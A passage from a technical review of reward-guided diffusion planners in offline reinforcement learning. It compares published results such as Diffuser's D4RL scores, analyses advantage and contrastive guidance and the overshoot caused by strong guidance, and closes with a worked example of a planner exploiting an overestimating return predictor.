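| Variance $\Sigma$ | Standard deviation | Push | New mean | Push as a share of the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 60% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.43 | 30% |
| 0.0025 | 0.05 | 0.0075 | 0.4075 | 15% |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.0003 | 0.4003 | 3% |

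The gradient's push shrinks faster than the random noise, so the guide mostly affects the rough shape of the plan and the prior determines the details. But this depends on the gradient staying moderate. At a variance of 0.0025, a gradient of 48 would still move the mean by 0.12, and the training objective doesn't prevent a network from having a gradient that large.

The right value of $\alpha$ is found by trial and error. Janner and colleagues use 0.1 for every locomotion task except Hopper with medium-expert data, where they use 0.0001.

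### What the implementations add

The published algorithm produces one plan and takes one gradient step per denoising step. The Diffuser example in Hugging Face's diffusion model library takes two gradient steps by default, which according to its notes matches the original implementation. Setting the number to zero turns off reward guidance, so the planner samples from the prior alone.

DI-engine takes one gradient step by default and lets the user set a higher number. It adds the push to the noisy array before the diffusion model processes it, whereas the published algorithm adds the push to the mean afterwards. In DI-engine, the prior can therefore always correct a push within the same step. The user can also turn the guide off for the last few denoising steps, but it stays on throughout by default. The last push is negligible anyway, because the variance at that step is almost exactly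 zero.

When DI-engine generates several plans at once, it sorts them by predicted return and executes the first action of the top one. It computes these predictions just before the final gradient step and the final denoising step, so they are slightly out of date by the time the plans are finished. Ranking can be used for planning without a gradient, so a planner that combines the two optimizes the predicted return twice. Someone who reads only the published formula would underestimate how much optimization such a planner does.

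### Diffuser's locomotion results

Janner and colleagues tested reward guidance in 2022 on nine D4RL locomotion datasets, covering three simulated bodies and three qualities of data. The guide used the same trajectories as the prior, so its only additional information about the environment was the recorded rewards. The "medium-expert" datasets combine recordings of a half-trained policy with those of an expert. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), one of the comparison methods, trains a policy with a critic that deliberately gives low values to actions missing from the data.

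| Dataset | Body | Behaviour cloning | CQL | Diffuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-expert | HalfCheetah | 55.2 | 91.6 | 88.9 |
| Medium-expert | Hopper | 52.5 | 105.4 | 103.3 |
| Medium-expert | Walker2d | 107.5 | 108.8 | 106.9 |
| Medium | HalfCheetah | 42.6 | 44.0 | 42.8 |
| Medium | Hopper | 52.9 | 58.5 | 74.3 |
| Medium | Walker2d | 75.3 | 72.5 | 79.6 |
| Medium-replay | HalfCheetah | 36.6 | 45.5 | 37.7 |
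| Medium-replay | Hopper | 18.1 | 95.0 | 93.6 |
| Medium-replay | Walker2d | 26.0 | 77.2 | 70.6 |
| **Average** | | **51.9** | **77.6** | **77.5** |

Diffuser clearly beat imitation but only matched CQL, which does not plan. The Trajectory Transformer, a planner that generates trajectories one number at a time, had the best average in the comparison, 78.9.

Almost nine tenths of Diffuser's lead over behaviour cloning comes from four datasets: medium-expert HalfCheetah and Hopper, and medium-replay Hopper and Walker2d. All four mix good and bad behaviour. On the medium datasets, where the quality is more uniform, Diffuser led by only 0.2 points on HalfCheetah and 4.3 on Walker2d, although it led by 21.4 on Hopper. This suggests that guidance mainly helps the planner pick out good behaviour already in the data. It did not do so on every mixed dataset, since Diffuser led by only about one point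 on medium-replay HalfCheetah.

The table has no column for Diffuser without its guide, so it does not isolate the effect of guidance. The unguided models of Nuti and colleagues are a rough substitute. They averaged 27.8 on the three medium-replay tasks, close to behaviour cloning's 26.9, whereas guided Diffuser averaged 67.3. The training runs differ, but a gap this large is hard to explain without the guide.

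The result on Hopper with medium-expert data is harder to explain. Diffuser scores almost twice as high as behaviour cloning there, yet its guidance scale is a thousand times smaller than on the other tasks. Such weak guidance is unlikely to explain the whole gain. Some of it may come from the diffusion model imitating the data better, or from steps outside the published formula, such as ranking.

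In another test, Janner and colleagues used Diffuser as an ordinary dynamics model inside model predictive path integral control (MPPI), a standard planner. MPPI tries many random variations of an action sequence, predicts where each one leads, and averages them with weights that grow exponentially with the predicted return. The combination did no better than acting at random. They conclude that Diffuser's success comes from combining modelling and planning rather than from more accurate predictions.

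That conclusion is plausible, but the test is harsh. MPPI requires predictions of what follows from arbitrary actions, most of them unlike anything in the recordings, while Diffuser learned to produce whole trajectories that look typical. The result shows that the prior is a poor simulator for an outside optimizer, but not that the gradient of a learned guide is safe to follow.

In Diffuser's maze experiments, Janner and colleagues fixed the start and goal points and used no reward gradient, so the results are not evidence about reward guidance.

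### Choosing what to differentiate

Any differentiable function of the plan can serve as a guide. A learned return predictor needs only recorded rewards, and it works even when nobody can write the reward as a formula or when the reward depends on something the plan does not include. But its accuracy is limited by its training data, and a new task requires a new predictor.

If a designer can write the aim as a function of the planned states and actions, a hand-written reward is simpler than a learned return predictor. For example, "keep the knee near this angle" becomes a squared distance, which needs no training and has no prediction error for a given plan. The designer can also combine several such terms and change their weights while the robot is running. However, the reward must have a useful gradient. A reward of 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise has zero gradient almost everywhere,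 so it can't guide the planner. A hand-written reward also scores the planned states whether or not the robot can reach them.

Even a perfectly accurate return describes only one possible future. An and Zhou (2026), in *DPDP*, note that the return of a high-scoring plan does not estimate the expected value of its first action over all possible outcomes. This is the same problem as with the gamble that looks attractive because the tilted distribution favours lucky outcomes. A value function addresses it by estimating the average return. $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under a given policy, and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy.

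Such a function, or critic, usually learns from single transitions. Training moves its estimate for an action towards the reward received plus the estimated value of the next state. The critic can therefore combine the good start of one recording with the good ending of another, which a predictor fitted to complete recorded returns does not do directly. But each estimate relies on other estimates, so an error in one can spread to others.

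An and Zhou use a critic, but they do not push the plan with it. Their planner generates only states. Several actions may lead to the planned next state $g$, and an ordinary inverse dynamics model prefers whichever was common in the data. *DPDP* replaces that preference with the preference of a policy trained using a critic:

$$p^*(a \mid s, g) \propto P(g \mid s, a)\, p_Q(a \mid s).$$

Here $P(g \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to $g$, and $p_Q$ is the critic-trained policy. On average, this change improved the original planner on D4RL's locomotion, AntMaze and Maze2D tasks. The modified planner also beat $p_Q$ alone on the two maze suites. On locomotion it still trailed $p_Q$, though by less than the original planner did, so planning states ahead seems to help most when the goal is far away.

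### Plans that end before the reward arrives

Denoising a long plan takes a lot of computation, so designers often use plans much shorter than the task. A guide based only on rewards within the plan leaves out any that come later. Foffano and colleagues illustrate this with a small decision problem in which the agent starts in state $s_1$, chooses $a_1$ or $a_2$ with equal probability, and has no further choices.

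A plan in this problem covers three steps. The path after $a_1$ has one reward larger than any in the first three steps after $a_2$, but the path after $a_2$ leads to a reward of 10 just after the plan ends. Steering by the return within the plan therefore favours $a_1$, although $a_2$ is better overall.

Foffano and colleagues propose steering by the advantage, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. Because $Q$ and $V$ include later rewards, the advantage does too. In the example they obtain an advantage of −7 for $a_1$ in $s_1$ and 0 for every other choice. (Their calculation uses value iteration, which compares each action with the best one. Compared with the fifty-fifty policy, the advantages would be −3.5 and +3.5, and the ranking would be the same.)

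Two methods turn the advantage into a guide. Exponential advantage guidance multiplies the probability of a trajectory by the exponential of its summed advantages. In the example, this gives $a_2$ a probability of 99.9%. Sigmoid advantage guidance weights each step by $1/(1+e^{-A})$, which gives $a_2$ a probability of 99.8%.

The two differ much more when an advantage is too high. If the critic wrongly gives an ordinary action an advantage of 7, the exponential version makes it about 1,100 times more likely relative to other actions. The sigmoid version does not even double its weight, since its weight can rise only from 0.5 to 1. The gradient shows the same effect:

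$$\nabla \log \frac{1}{1+e^{-A}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{A}}\, \nabla A.$$

The factor in front is 0.5 when the advantage is 0 and falls to about 0.05 when it is 3, so the guide has almost no effect once an action looks clearly good. Foffano and colleagues therefore describe the sigmoid as the conservative choice and the exponential as more vulnerable to errors in the critic.

They also prove that either guide corresponds to trajectories from a policy at least as good as the current one, with extra weight on some of them. The average advantage of a policy's own actions is zero by definition. Favouring actions with higher advantages can only raise that average, so by a standard theorem the new policy is no worse. The proof assumes that the advantages are correct and that the sampler draws exactly from the intended distribution, and neither is true in practice.

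In their experiments, the diffusion model does not plan the agent's moves. It generates short imaginary trajectories on which a separate policy trains, while the agent continues to collect real experience, up to 1.5 million steps. The guide pushes only the states, and the actions follow the current policy. Their baseline, PolyGRAD, works the same way without a reward or advantage guide. They also added a guide in the style of Diffuser, which sums the rewards inside each short trajectory. The final returns were:

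| Task | Exponential advantage | Sigmoid advantage | Diffuser-style reward | PolyGRAD alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,865 ± 157 | 4,642 ± 163 | 4,188 ± 490 | 3,879 ± 626 |
| Walker | 3,794 ± 165 | 3,845 ± 362 | 3,778 ± 295 | 3,489 ± 457 |
| Reacher | −3.90 ± 0.13 | −3.87 ± 0.37 | −3.96 ± 0.40 | −4.48 ± 0.13 |
| Hopper | 3,329 ± 39 | 3,268 ± 25 | 3,354 ± 25 | 3,347 ± 52 |

The advantage guides clearly help on HalfCheetah, where the exponential version earned 16% more than the Diffuser-style guide. On Walker and Reacher, their lead over that guide was well within the reported spread. On Hopper, the advantage guides did slightly worse than PolyGRAD alone, which Foffano and colleagues attribute to chance. The paper's claim of margins of up to a factor of two holds only against conventional methods that don't use a diffusion model.

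They also suggest that the sigmoid performed best on Walker because the value function there is harder to learn. That explanation would fit the theory, but the difference of about 50 points is too small to support it. The short-horizon problem is real, but in these tasks it usually reduced performance only slightly.

Instead of using an advantage guide, one can add an estimated value for the last state of the plan, or train the return predictor on rewards up to the end of each recorded episode. With the latter, the target depends partly on how well the recorded policy happened to continue after the plan's last step.

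### Explicit rewards on a walking robot

*Flexible Locomotion Learning with Diffusion Model Predictive Control* (Huang, Balim and colleagues, 2025) applies reward guidance to a real four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2. Its planner generates states and actions together, 11 steps at a time, with ten denoising steps. Most of the rewards are formulas, so that the robot can take on new aims without retraining the diffusion model. One penalizes the squared distance between the planned joint angles and a target posture, and others penalize high joint speeds or a tilted body.

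The planner uses learned reward predictors where a formula is not practical. For example, the robot's observations do not include its body height, so a trained network predicts the height reward from a noisy sequence of joint movements. The planner adds the formula-based and learned rewards together with adjustable weights.

After each denoising step, the planner moves the sampled array along $\lambda \Sigma \nabla R$, where $R$ is the combined reward and $\lambda$ is the guidance scale. It then clips any value outside the permitted range and resets the first state. It does this for several candidate plans in parallel and executes the one with the highest reward.

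In simulation, Huang and colleagues measured how far the executed behaviour was from each aim, with the gradient and the ranking switched on separately. Lower penalties are better, and each row has its own scale:

| Aim | One plan, no gradient | Best of 10, no gradient | One plan, gradient | Best of 10, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low energy use | 0.825 | 0.664 | 0.519 | 0.498 |
| Balance | 0.768 | 0.663 | 0.562 | 0.564 |
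| Rear legs extended | 0.484 | 0.348 | 0.296 | 0.317 |
| Rear legs bent | 0.240 | 0.238 | 0.209 | 0.208 |
| Low joint speed | 0.973 | 0.752 | 0.762 | 0.697 |
| Low joint acceleration | 0.349 | 0.263 | 0.267 | 0.259 |

The gradient did better than ranking on the first four aims. For joint speed and acceleration, choosing the best of ten unguided plans worked about as well as the gradient. Adding ranking to the gradient helped little, and for balance and extended rear legs the penalty rose slightly. These increases may be noise, but the plan with the highest predicted reward need not be the best one to execute.

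Hard limits worked even better for goals the planner could enforce directly. Clipping the planned values, with one candidate and no gradient, reduced the joint-speed penalty to 0.553 and the two rear-leg penalties to 0.183 and 0.168, all lower than with any combination in the table.

On the real robot, the energy reward reduced battery use by about 20%. A height reward made the robot lower its body from 25 to 18 cm while walking. The training data included both heights but no transition between them, so the planner had to generate one itself. In another test, Huang and colleagues swung a 3.8 kg weight into the robot's side. The robot recovered from 90% of the hardest hits with the balance reward and the limits on, and from 60% without them.

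The rewards could not make up for a weak prior. Huang and colleagues first trained the diffusion model on demonstrations from an unvarying simulated environment. At a commanded speed of 1 m/s, this planner stayed stable in only 18.4% of simulated runs, and the real robot never completed a 10-metre course. They then let the planner act in varied simulated environments and retrained the prior on the trajectories with the highest actual returns $R_r$, weighting each by $\exp(R_r/T)$, where $T$ is a temperature. Stability rose to 98.8%, and the real robot completed every run.

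This weighting has the same exponential form as the tilted distribution, but it uses the returns of executed plans instead of the guide's predicted returns. A high predicted return therefore adds no weight to a plan that fails when the robot executes it.

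## How steered samples differ from the intended distribution

Even if the return $J(\tau)$ of every finished plan is known exactly, guided denoising can miss the tilted distribution, because the sampler applies the guide to arrays that are still partly noise. Such an array could turn into many different plans, so it has no single return. The guide has to combine the returns of those plans into one number, whose gradient the sampler follows. Only one way of combining them leads to the tilted distribution, and Diffuser's training uses a different one.

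### The exact guide for a noisy trajectory

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Energy Prediction for Exact Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, derived the correct rule. Start with the tilted distribution of finished plans, $p(\tau^0)\exp(J(\tau^0))/Z$, and add noise to those plans in the usual way. A sampler that is to end at the tilted distribution has to reverse this process, so at noise level $i$ it needs the density of the noised tilted plans:

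$$\tilde p(\tau^i) = \int q(\tau^i \mid \tau^0)\, p(\tau^0)\, \frac{e^{J(\tau^0)}}{Z}\, d\tau^0.$$

Here $q(\tau^i \mid \tau^0)$ is the Gaussian that adds the noise. By Bayes' rule, $q(\tau^i \mid \tau^0)\,p(\tau^0)$ equals $p(\tau^i)\,p(\tau^0 \mid \tau^i)$, where $p(\tau^0 \mid \tau^i)$ is the probability that the noisy trajectory came from the clean one. The factor $p(\tau^i)$ does not depend on $\tau^0$, so it moves outside the integral and leaves an average:

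$$\tilde p(\tau^i) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p(\tau^i)\, \mathbb{E}\left[e^{J(\tau^0)} \mid \tau^i\right].$$

Taking logarithms and gradients gives

$$\nabla \log \tilde p(\tau^i) = \nabla \log p(\tau^i) + \nabla \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{J(\tau^0)} \mid \tau^i\right].$$

The diffusion model supplies the first term, so the exact guide is $\log \mathbb{E}[\exp J(\tau^0) \mid \tau^i]$. Diffuser trains its guide to minimize average squared error, so the guide learns the plain average, $\mathbb{E}[J(\tau^0) \mid \tau^i]$, instead.

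The exact guide is never below the plain average, and the two are equal only when the noisy trajectory leaves no doubt about the return. An underestimate would do no harm if it were the same everywhere, since the sampler uses only the gradient. But it is larger where the return is more uncertain. For small uncertainties,

$$\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{J} \mid \tau^i\right] \approx \mathbb{E}[J \mid \tau^i] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(J \mid \tau^i).$$

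The exact guide thus gives some weight to noisy trajectories that could still become very good plans. This optimism is justified, unlike the similar optimism about gambles in random environments, because the uncertainty is about which plan the denoising will produce, and the later guided steps influence that.

Image classifiers don't have this problem. A classifier trained on noisy pictures learns the average probability of the label "dog" over all the clean pictures that could lie behind the noise, and the sampler then takes the logarithm of that average. Diffuser treats the return as a log-probability, so its guide averages log-probabilities instead.

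Another common shortcut avoids training a guide on noisy inputs by evaluating the return at the diffusion model's best estimate of the clean trajectory, $\mathbb{E}[\tau^0 \mid \tau^i]$. This estimate is an average of possible plans, so it may not be a sensible plan itself. For example, if the noisy trajectory could become a route to the left or right of an obstacle, the average may run into the obstacle. Lu and colleagues show that this shortcut adds a second approximation to the one in the squared-error guide. In their two-dimensional tests, it produced the worst samples of the three methods.

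### A worked example

Suppose a noisy trajectory will end with a return of 2 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The squared-error guide equals $2p$, and the exact guide equals $\log(1 + (e^2 - 1)p)$. By the chain rule, the gradient of each guide is its slope in $p$ times the gradient of $p$, so the slope determines how strongly each guide steers the trajectory towards success.

| Probability of success $p$ | Squared-error guide | Exact guide | Slope of squared-error guide | Slope of exact guide |
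|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 2 | 4.84 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.43 | 2 | 1.52 |
| 0.95 | 1.90 | 1.96 | 2 | 0.90 |

Both guides rise from 0 to 2 as $p$ goes from 0 to 1, so they differ only in how strongly they push at each value of $p$. Below about $p = 0.34$, the squared-error guide pushes too weakly. At 0.05 it has only 41% of the correct strength, so a planner can easily miss a rare route to a high return. Above 0.34 it pushes too hard, reaching 2.2 times the correct strength at 0.95. Success is already likely there, so the extra push mostly moves the plan further in whatever direction first made it likely.

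### Learning the exact guide by comparing trajectories

One can't compute $\mathbb{E}[\exp J(\tau^0) \mid \tau^i]$ directly, because that would mean averaging over every clean trajectory behind the noise. Lu and colleagues train a network to estimate its logarithm with a method called contrastive energy prediction. ("Energy" here means the negative of the return.)

The method takes $K$ clean samples and gives each a label proportional to the exponential of its return. If three trajectories have returns of 0, 0 and 2, the labels are about 11%, 11% and 79%. It then adds noise to all of them at the same level, and the network $f$ assigns a number to each noisy copy. A softmax turns these numbers into shares that add up to 1, and training brings the shares close to the labels by minimizing

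$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{J(\tau^0_k)}}{\sum_j e^{J(\tau^0_j)}}\, \log \frac{e^{f(\tau^i_k,\, i)}}{\sum_j e^{f(\tau^i_j,\, i)}}.$$

When several clean trajectories could have produced the same noisy one, the network's best prediction is the average of their labels, which is an average of exponentials. Adding a constant to every $f$ leaves the shares unchanged, so the network learns the guide only up to a constant, which does not affect the gradient.

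Lu and colleagues prove that the gradient of $f$ is exactly right given unlimited data and a network of unlimited capacity, but their proof covers a version of the loss whose labels are the raw exponentials. Those can become huge and make training unstable, so in practice the labels are scaled to add up to 1, as above. This scaling introduces a bias that disappears as $K$ grows.

Lu and colleagues tested the method on D4RL by steering single actions instead of whole trajectories. A diffusion model imitates the recorded actions in each state, and the guide pushes the action towards higher values of a learned critic $Q$. Training the guide requires comparing several actions for the same state, but the dataset usually has only one, so the diffusion model generates them in advance, 16 per state for locomotion and 32 for AntMaze. They compared the result with three alternatives. One trains the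 guide by squared error, as Diffuser does. Another fits the exponential of the guide to the exponential of the value, which is also exact in theory. The third uses no gradient and executes whichever of 50 sampled actions has the highest critic value.

| Method | Average score on locomotion | Average score on AntMaze |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive guide | 86.6 | 78.3 |
| Best of 50, no gradient | 76.9 | 63.0 |
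| Squared-error guide | 68.0 | 46.4 |
| Squared error on exponentials | 58.1 | 24.5 |

The contrastive guide did best on both sets of tasks. The other exact method did worst because a few large exponentials dominate its loss when the critic is noisy, so exactness in theory does not guarantee good results. The experiment may overstate the gap between the contrastive and squared-error guides. Lu and colleagues changed only the training loss and kept all other settings the same, which could favour the method they had designed those settings for. The experiment also provides little direct evidence about trajectory planners, where the guide has to evaluate hundreds of numbers at once.

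The contrastive method had no advantage on images with ordinary class labels, where classifier guidance is already exact in theory. At 128 × 128 resolution, the contrastive method scored 3.17 on a standard measure of image quality and classifier guidance scored 2.97 (lower is better).

*Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a related loss for agents that train on recorded data and then continue learning from live experience. Its networks learn to distinguish positive from negative samples, and the positive samples for the network that steers actions are those the current policy would choose.

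### Why the guidance scale is not a temperature

Even with the contrastive guide, Lu and colleagues multiplied the gradient by a guidance scale, which they chose by testing several values. In 14 of their 15 tasks, the chosen scale was above 1, and in two it was 10. Their best scores in those 14 tasks therefore did not come from sampling the distribution they had trained the guide for.

The tilted distribution $p_\alpha$ has the scale inside the exponential, so its exact guide is $\log \mathbb{E}[\exp(\alpha J) \mid \tau^i]$. Multiplying the gradient by $\alpha$ corresponds to the guide $\alpha \log \mathbb{E}[\exp J \mid \tau^i]$ instead. These guides agree on a finished plan but differ on a noisy one. Lu and colleagues treat $\alpha$ and the gradient multiplier as separate settings and tune both. They suspect they need the multiplier because their network isn't expressive enough to learn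 the sharper guide that a larger $\alpha$ requires.

In the example with returns of 2 and 0, the slopes in $p$ at $\alpha = 10$ are as follows:

| Probability of success $p$ | Exact guide for $\alpha = 10$ | Exact guide for $\alpha = 1$, times 10 | Squared-error guide, times 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 63.5 | 20 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 48.4 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 15.2 | 20 |
| 0.95 | 1.05 | 9.0 | 20 |

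The correct guide pushes samples extremely hard while success is unlikely and almost stops once success is likely. Both scaled guides push too weakly at the start and far too hard at the end. When the probability of success is $p = 0.95$, the scaled squared-error guide pushes 19 times as hard as the correct guide.

Changing the guidance scale also changes the samples for yes/no conditions such as "the plan ends at the goal", even though the target distribution is the same at every scale. A noisy trajectory meets the condition with some probability between 0 and 1, and the sampler multiplies the gradient of that probability's logarithm by the scale. A scale of 10 therefore pushes the trajectory ten times as hard as a scale of 1.

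### Strong guidance and the edge of the data

Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024), in *What does guidance do?*, worked out where samples end up in this situation. The underlying problem they describe is that tilting a distribution and then adding noise gives a different result from adding noise first and then tilting.

The paper's main theorem concerns data on a line with two classes. One class occupies an interval such as 1 to 2, and the other its mirror image, −2 to −1. Guidance steers the sampler toward the positive class. Every point between 1 and 2 certainly belongs to that class, so guidance of any strength should leave the class's distribution unchanged. Instead, as guidance gets stronger, the samples concentrate just below 2, at the end farthest from the other class. This happens even if the diffusion model and the guide have no errors.

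Steered samples differ from the intended distribution because they overshoot. While the array is noisy, its eventual class is uncertain, and the amplified gradient drives it away from the wrong class. This pushes it past the far edge of the data, into a region where even noisy data is rare. As the noise clears, the diffusion model pulls it back, and it stops just inside the edge.

A second theorem replaces the intervals with two overlapping bell curves, centred at 1 and −1, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the guidance scale is $1 + w$ and $w is large enough, the samples almost always lie above $\sqrt{w}$. The tilted distribution moves outwards much more slowly, roughly with the logarithm of $w$. At $w = 100$ it peaks at about 2.5, whereas $\sqrt{w}$ is 10. If 100 is large enough for the theorem to apply, nearly all samples are at least nine standard deviations from the centre of the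 intended class.

Errors in the diffusion model make the overshoot more dangerous. Training keeps these errors small on average over the noisy data, but regions where data is rare barely count toward that average, and the overshoot takes the sampler into those regions. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that for any level of average error, however small, there are distributions and faulty models for which sufficiently strong guidance leaves nearly all samples outside the data. In their construction, the model is wrong only far out in the tail, and a sampler that reaches that region remains in it.

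This is an existence result with unrealistic numbers. In the proof, the faulty region begins at $\ln(w)/32$, which must be at least 2, so $w$ must be at least $e^{64}$, or about $6 \times 10^{27}$. Chidambaram and colleagues say they did not try to find the smallest $w$ for which their theorems hold.

Their experiments show problems at ordinary scales. For two separated squares and for handwritten digits, a scale of $w = 3$ gave the best samples of the values tried, and larger values produced a visible overshoot and return. For a large collection of photographs, the generated pixel values stayed within the valid range up to a scale of 5, and at higher scales the images developed visual oddities.

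Chidambaram and colleagues did not study planners. Their theorems assume one dimension, two classes and a deterministic sampler, whereas Diffuser adds noise at every step. The digit experiment did use a random sampler and showed the same overshoot. It is also unclear which planners count as strongly guided. The strength of the guidance depends on the units of the return as well as the scale, so Diffuser's usual scale of 0.1 is not necessarily weak.

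The mechanism nevertheless applies well to planners. For example, if faster running always raises the predicted return, an amplified gradient will first favour the fastest gaits in the data, and then gaits faster than any in the data.

### Does the error grow with the size of the plan?

A plan in the largest maze contains 2,304 numbers, far more than the examples above. Lee and Choi (2025), in *Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning*, study the error for trajectory planners in particular. They define the guidance gap as the length of the difference between the exact gradient and the one that squared-error training aims for:

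$$\Delta(\tau^i) = \left\| \nabla \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{J(\tau^0)} \mid \tau^i\right] - \nabla\, \mathbb{E}\left[J(\tau^0) \mid \tau^i\right] \right\|.$$

For a trajectory of $d$ numbers and a return that is not constant, their proposition states that some noisy trajectory exists for which

$$\Delta(\tau^i) \geq \frac{c\sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_i}},$$

where $c$ does not depend on $d$. If so, quadrupling the length of a plan would double this lower bound. Lee and Choi conclude that long plans with many states and actions suffer most, and that the gap is the main reason why guided planners produce infeasible plans. Their remedy, LoMAP, projects each partly denoised plan back towards similar recorded trajectories.

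The proposition supports only the weaker claim that at least one noisy trajectory has a large gap. A typical trajectory may not have one, and the sampler may never come near the one that does.

The proof also has a weak step. It assumes that the clean trajectories behind a noisy one form a Gaussian cloud with the same spread in every direction, and it writes the gap as

$$\Delta(\tau^i) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_i}} \left\| \mathbb{E}[\delta\, \epsilon] \right\|, \qquad \delta = \frac{e^{J}}{\mathbb{E}[e^{J}]} - J,$$

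where $\epsilon$ is the noise. The length of $\epsilon$ is about $\sqrt{d}$, and the proof asserts that one can choose a noisy trajectory for which $\delta$ and $\epsilon$ stay aligned. But the formula averages over many draws of $\epsilon$, which point in different directions and largely cancel. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the length of the average cannot exceed the standard deviation of $\delta$, whatever the dimension. Under the proof's own assumption, then, the gap can grow like $\sqrt{d}$ only if the spread of $\delta$ does.

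The gap between steered samples and the intended distribution could grow with plan length when a longer plan collects more rewards, since the sum of many independent rewards varies more than a single one. This is less likely in a task like AntMaze, where the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal. The remaining uncertainty in the return is probably a better guide to the size of the gap than the number of entries in the plan.

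### Which gradients stay within the data

The wrong gradient can still lead to a feasible plan, though a different one. Whether it pushes the plan away from the data depends on its direction. *Gradient Guidance for Diffusion Models* (Guo, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) analyses this for data that lies in a linear subspace, a flat surface of few dimensions inside a space of many. Plans can have this structure. For example, if every planned position must equal the previous position plus the velocity, positions and velocities cannot vary independently, and a push that changes only the positions breaks the rule.

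The simplest form of guidance evaluates the reward's own gradient at the noisy sample. Guo and colleagues prove that this can push samples away from the data even when all real data has the same reward. In their example, the data lies in a subspace and the reward increases only in a direction perpendicular to it. The gradient still pushes samples in that direction, and the average sample ends up off the subspace by an amount that grows with the strength of the guidance.

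They recommend taking the gradient through the denoised estimate instead. For a reward with gradient $g$ and a target value $y$, their guide is

$$-\beta_i\, \nabla_{\tau^i} \left(y - g^\top\, \mathbb{E}[\tau^0 \mid \tau^i]\right)^2,$$

where $\beta_i$ sets the strength. The denoised estimate always lies in the subspace, and it depends only on the part of the noisy sample that lies there too. The gradient therefore has no component that points out of the subspace, whatever the distribution of the data within it. In a simulation with 16-dimensional data inside a 64-dimensional space, this guide kept samples much closer to the subspace than the simple gradient did.

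This is the same kind of shortcut that approximates the exact guide worst in the comparison by Lu and colleagues. A guide can keep samples within the data without sampling the right distribution.

The same reasoning applies to guides that learn from noisy trajectories. If the clean trajectories lie in a linear subspace, their probabilities given a noisy trajectory depend only on the part of it that lies in the subspace. The exact guide and a perfectly trained squared-error guide therefore both stay within the subspace, and so does the guidance gap between them. In this setting, the gap cannot push plans off the subspace, contrary to what Lee and Choi's argument suggests, though it can still push them to unusual places within it.

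A learned guide's gradient can be unreliable in directions perpendicular to the data. At low noise levels, the training inputs hardly vary in those directions, so training hardly constrains the network's slope there. Hand-written rewards are riskier still if the planner differentiates them directly at the noisy trajectory, because the reward formula ignores the data's structure. Feasible trajectories also rarely form a flat subspace, because real dynamics are nonlinear and walls leave holes in the set of possible plans.

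Guo and colleagues also show what their guide optimizes if one applies it repeatedly. Each round generates a batch of samples, computes the reward's gradient at their average, and uses that gradient to guide the next batch. For a smooth, concave reward $f$ and a diffusion model with a linear score, which amounts to fitting a Gaussian to the data, the average sample approaches the point in the subspace that maximizes

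$$f(x) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,(x - \bar\mu)^\top\, \bar\Sigma^{-1} (x - \bar\mu).$$

Here $\bar\mu$ and $\bar\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the training data, and $\lambda$ must exceed a bound set by the reward's curvature. The penalty is $\lambda$ times the negative log-density of the fitted Gaussian, up to a constant. The solution is therefore the most probable point of the tilted distribution with $\alpha = 1/\lambda$. In this simple case, guided sampling is a regularized optimizer whose regularization comes from the training data.

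Retraining the diffusion model on its own guided samples after each round removes the penalty, and the average sample approaches the highest reward in the subspace. In the simulation, it also moved samples farther from the subspace, even with the recommended guide.

Guo and colleagues, who also did not test planners, ran their largest experiment on the image generator Stable Diffusion. They guided it with an artificial reward, a standard image network whose last layer had random weights. Over successive rounds of guidance, without retraining, the reward rose and levelled off, while the images went from photorealistic to increasingly abstract.

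## How a planner comes to exploit its return predictor

Guided denoising can miss its target distribution even when the exact return of every finished plan is known. A real planner usually has only a learned guide, which adds errors of its own. Training keeps these errors small on average over the recorded trajectories, where overestimates and underestimates balance out. Steering upsets this balance because it makes plans with high predicted returns more likely, and a prediction can be high either because the plan is good or because the guide overestimates it. Steered plans therefore include more overestimated ones than the recordings do.

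### A worked example

Suppose a single number $x$ describes each plan, such as how much faster than usual a robot runs. In the recordings, $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, written $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$. The true return is

$$J(x) = x - \frac{x^2}{4}.$$

It rises with speed until $x = 2$, where it equals 1, and falls beyond that because the robot starts to stumble.

We now fit a linear guide to these recordings by least squares. Its slope is the covariance of $x$ and $J$ divided by the variance of $x$. Since $x$ and $x^2$ are uncorrelated in a symmetric distribution, the slope is 1. The average return is $-1/4$, so the guide is $\hat J(x) = x - 1/4$.

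This is a good predictor by the usual standards, since it explains 89% of the variance in return. Its error is

$$\hat J(x) - J(x) = \frac{x^2 - 1}{4},$$

which averages zero over the recordings. For plans between −1 and 1, the guide underestimates the return by at most 0.25. Outside that range it overestimates, and the error grows with the square of $x$.

Steering with guidance scale $\alpha$ multiplies the density of the recordings, which is proportional to $e^{-x^2/2}$, by $e^{\alpha x}$. Completing the square gives $e^{-(x-\alpha)^2/2}$ up to a constant, so the steered plans follow $\mathcal{N}(\alpha, 1)$. Their average predicted return is $\alpha - 1/4$. The average of $x^2$ is $\alpha^2 + 1$, so their average true return is $\alpha - (\alpha^2+1)/4$, which is $\alpha^2/4$ lower than predicted.

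| Guidance scale $\alpha$ | Predicted return | True return | Gap | True return with a perfect guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 3.75 | −0.25 | 4 | 0.81 |
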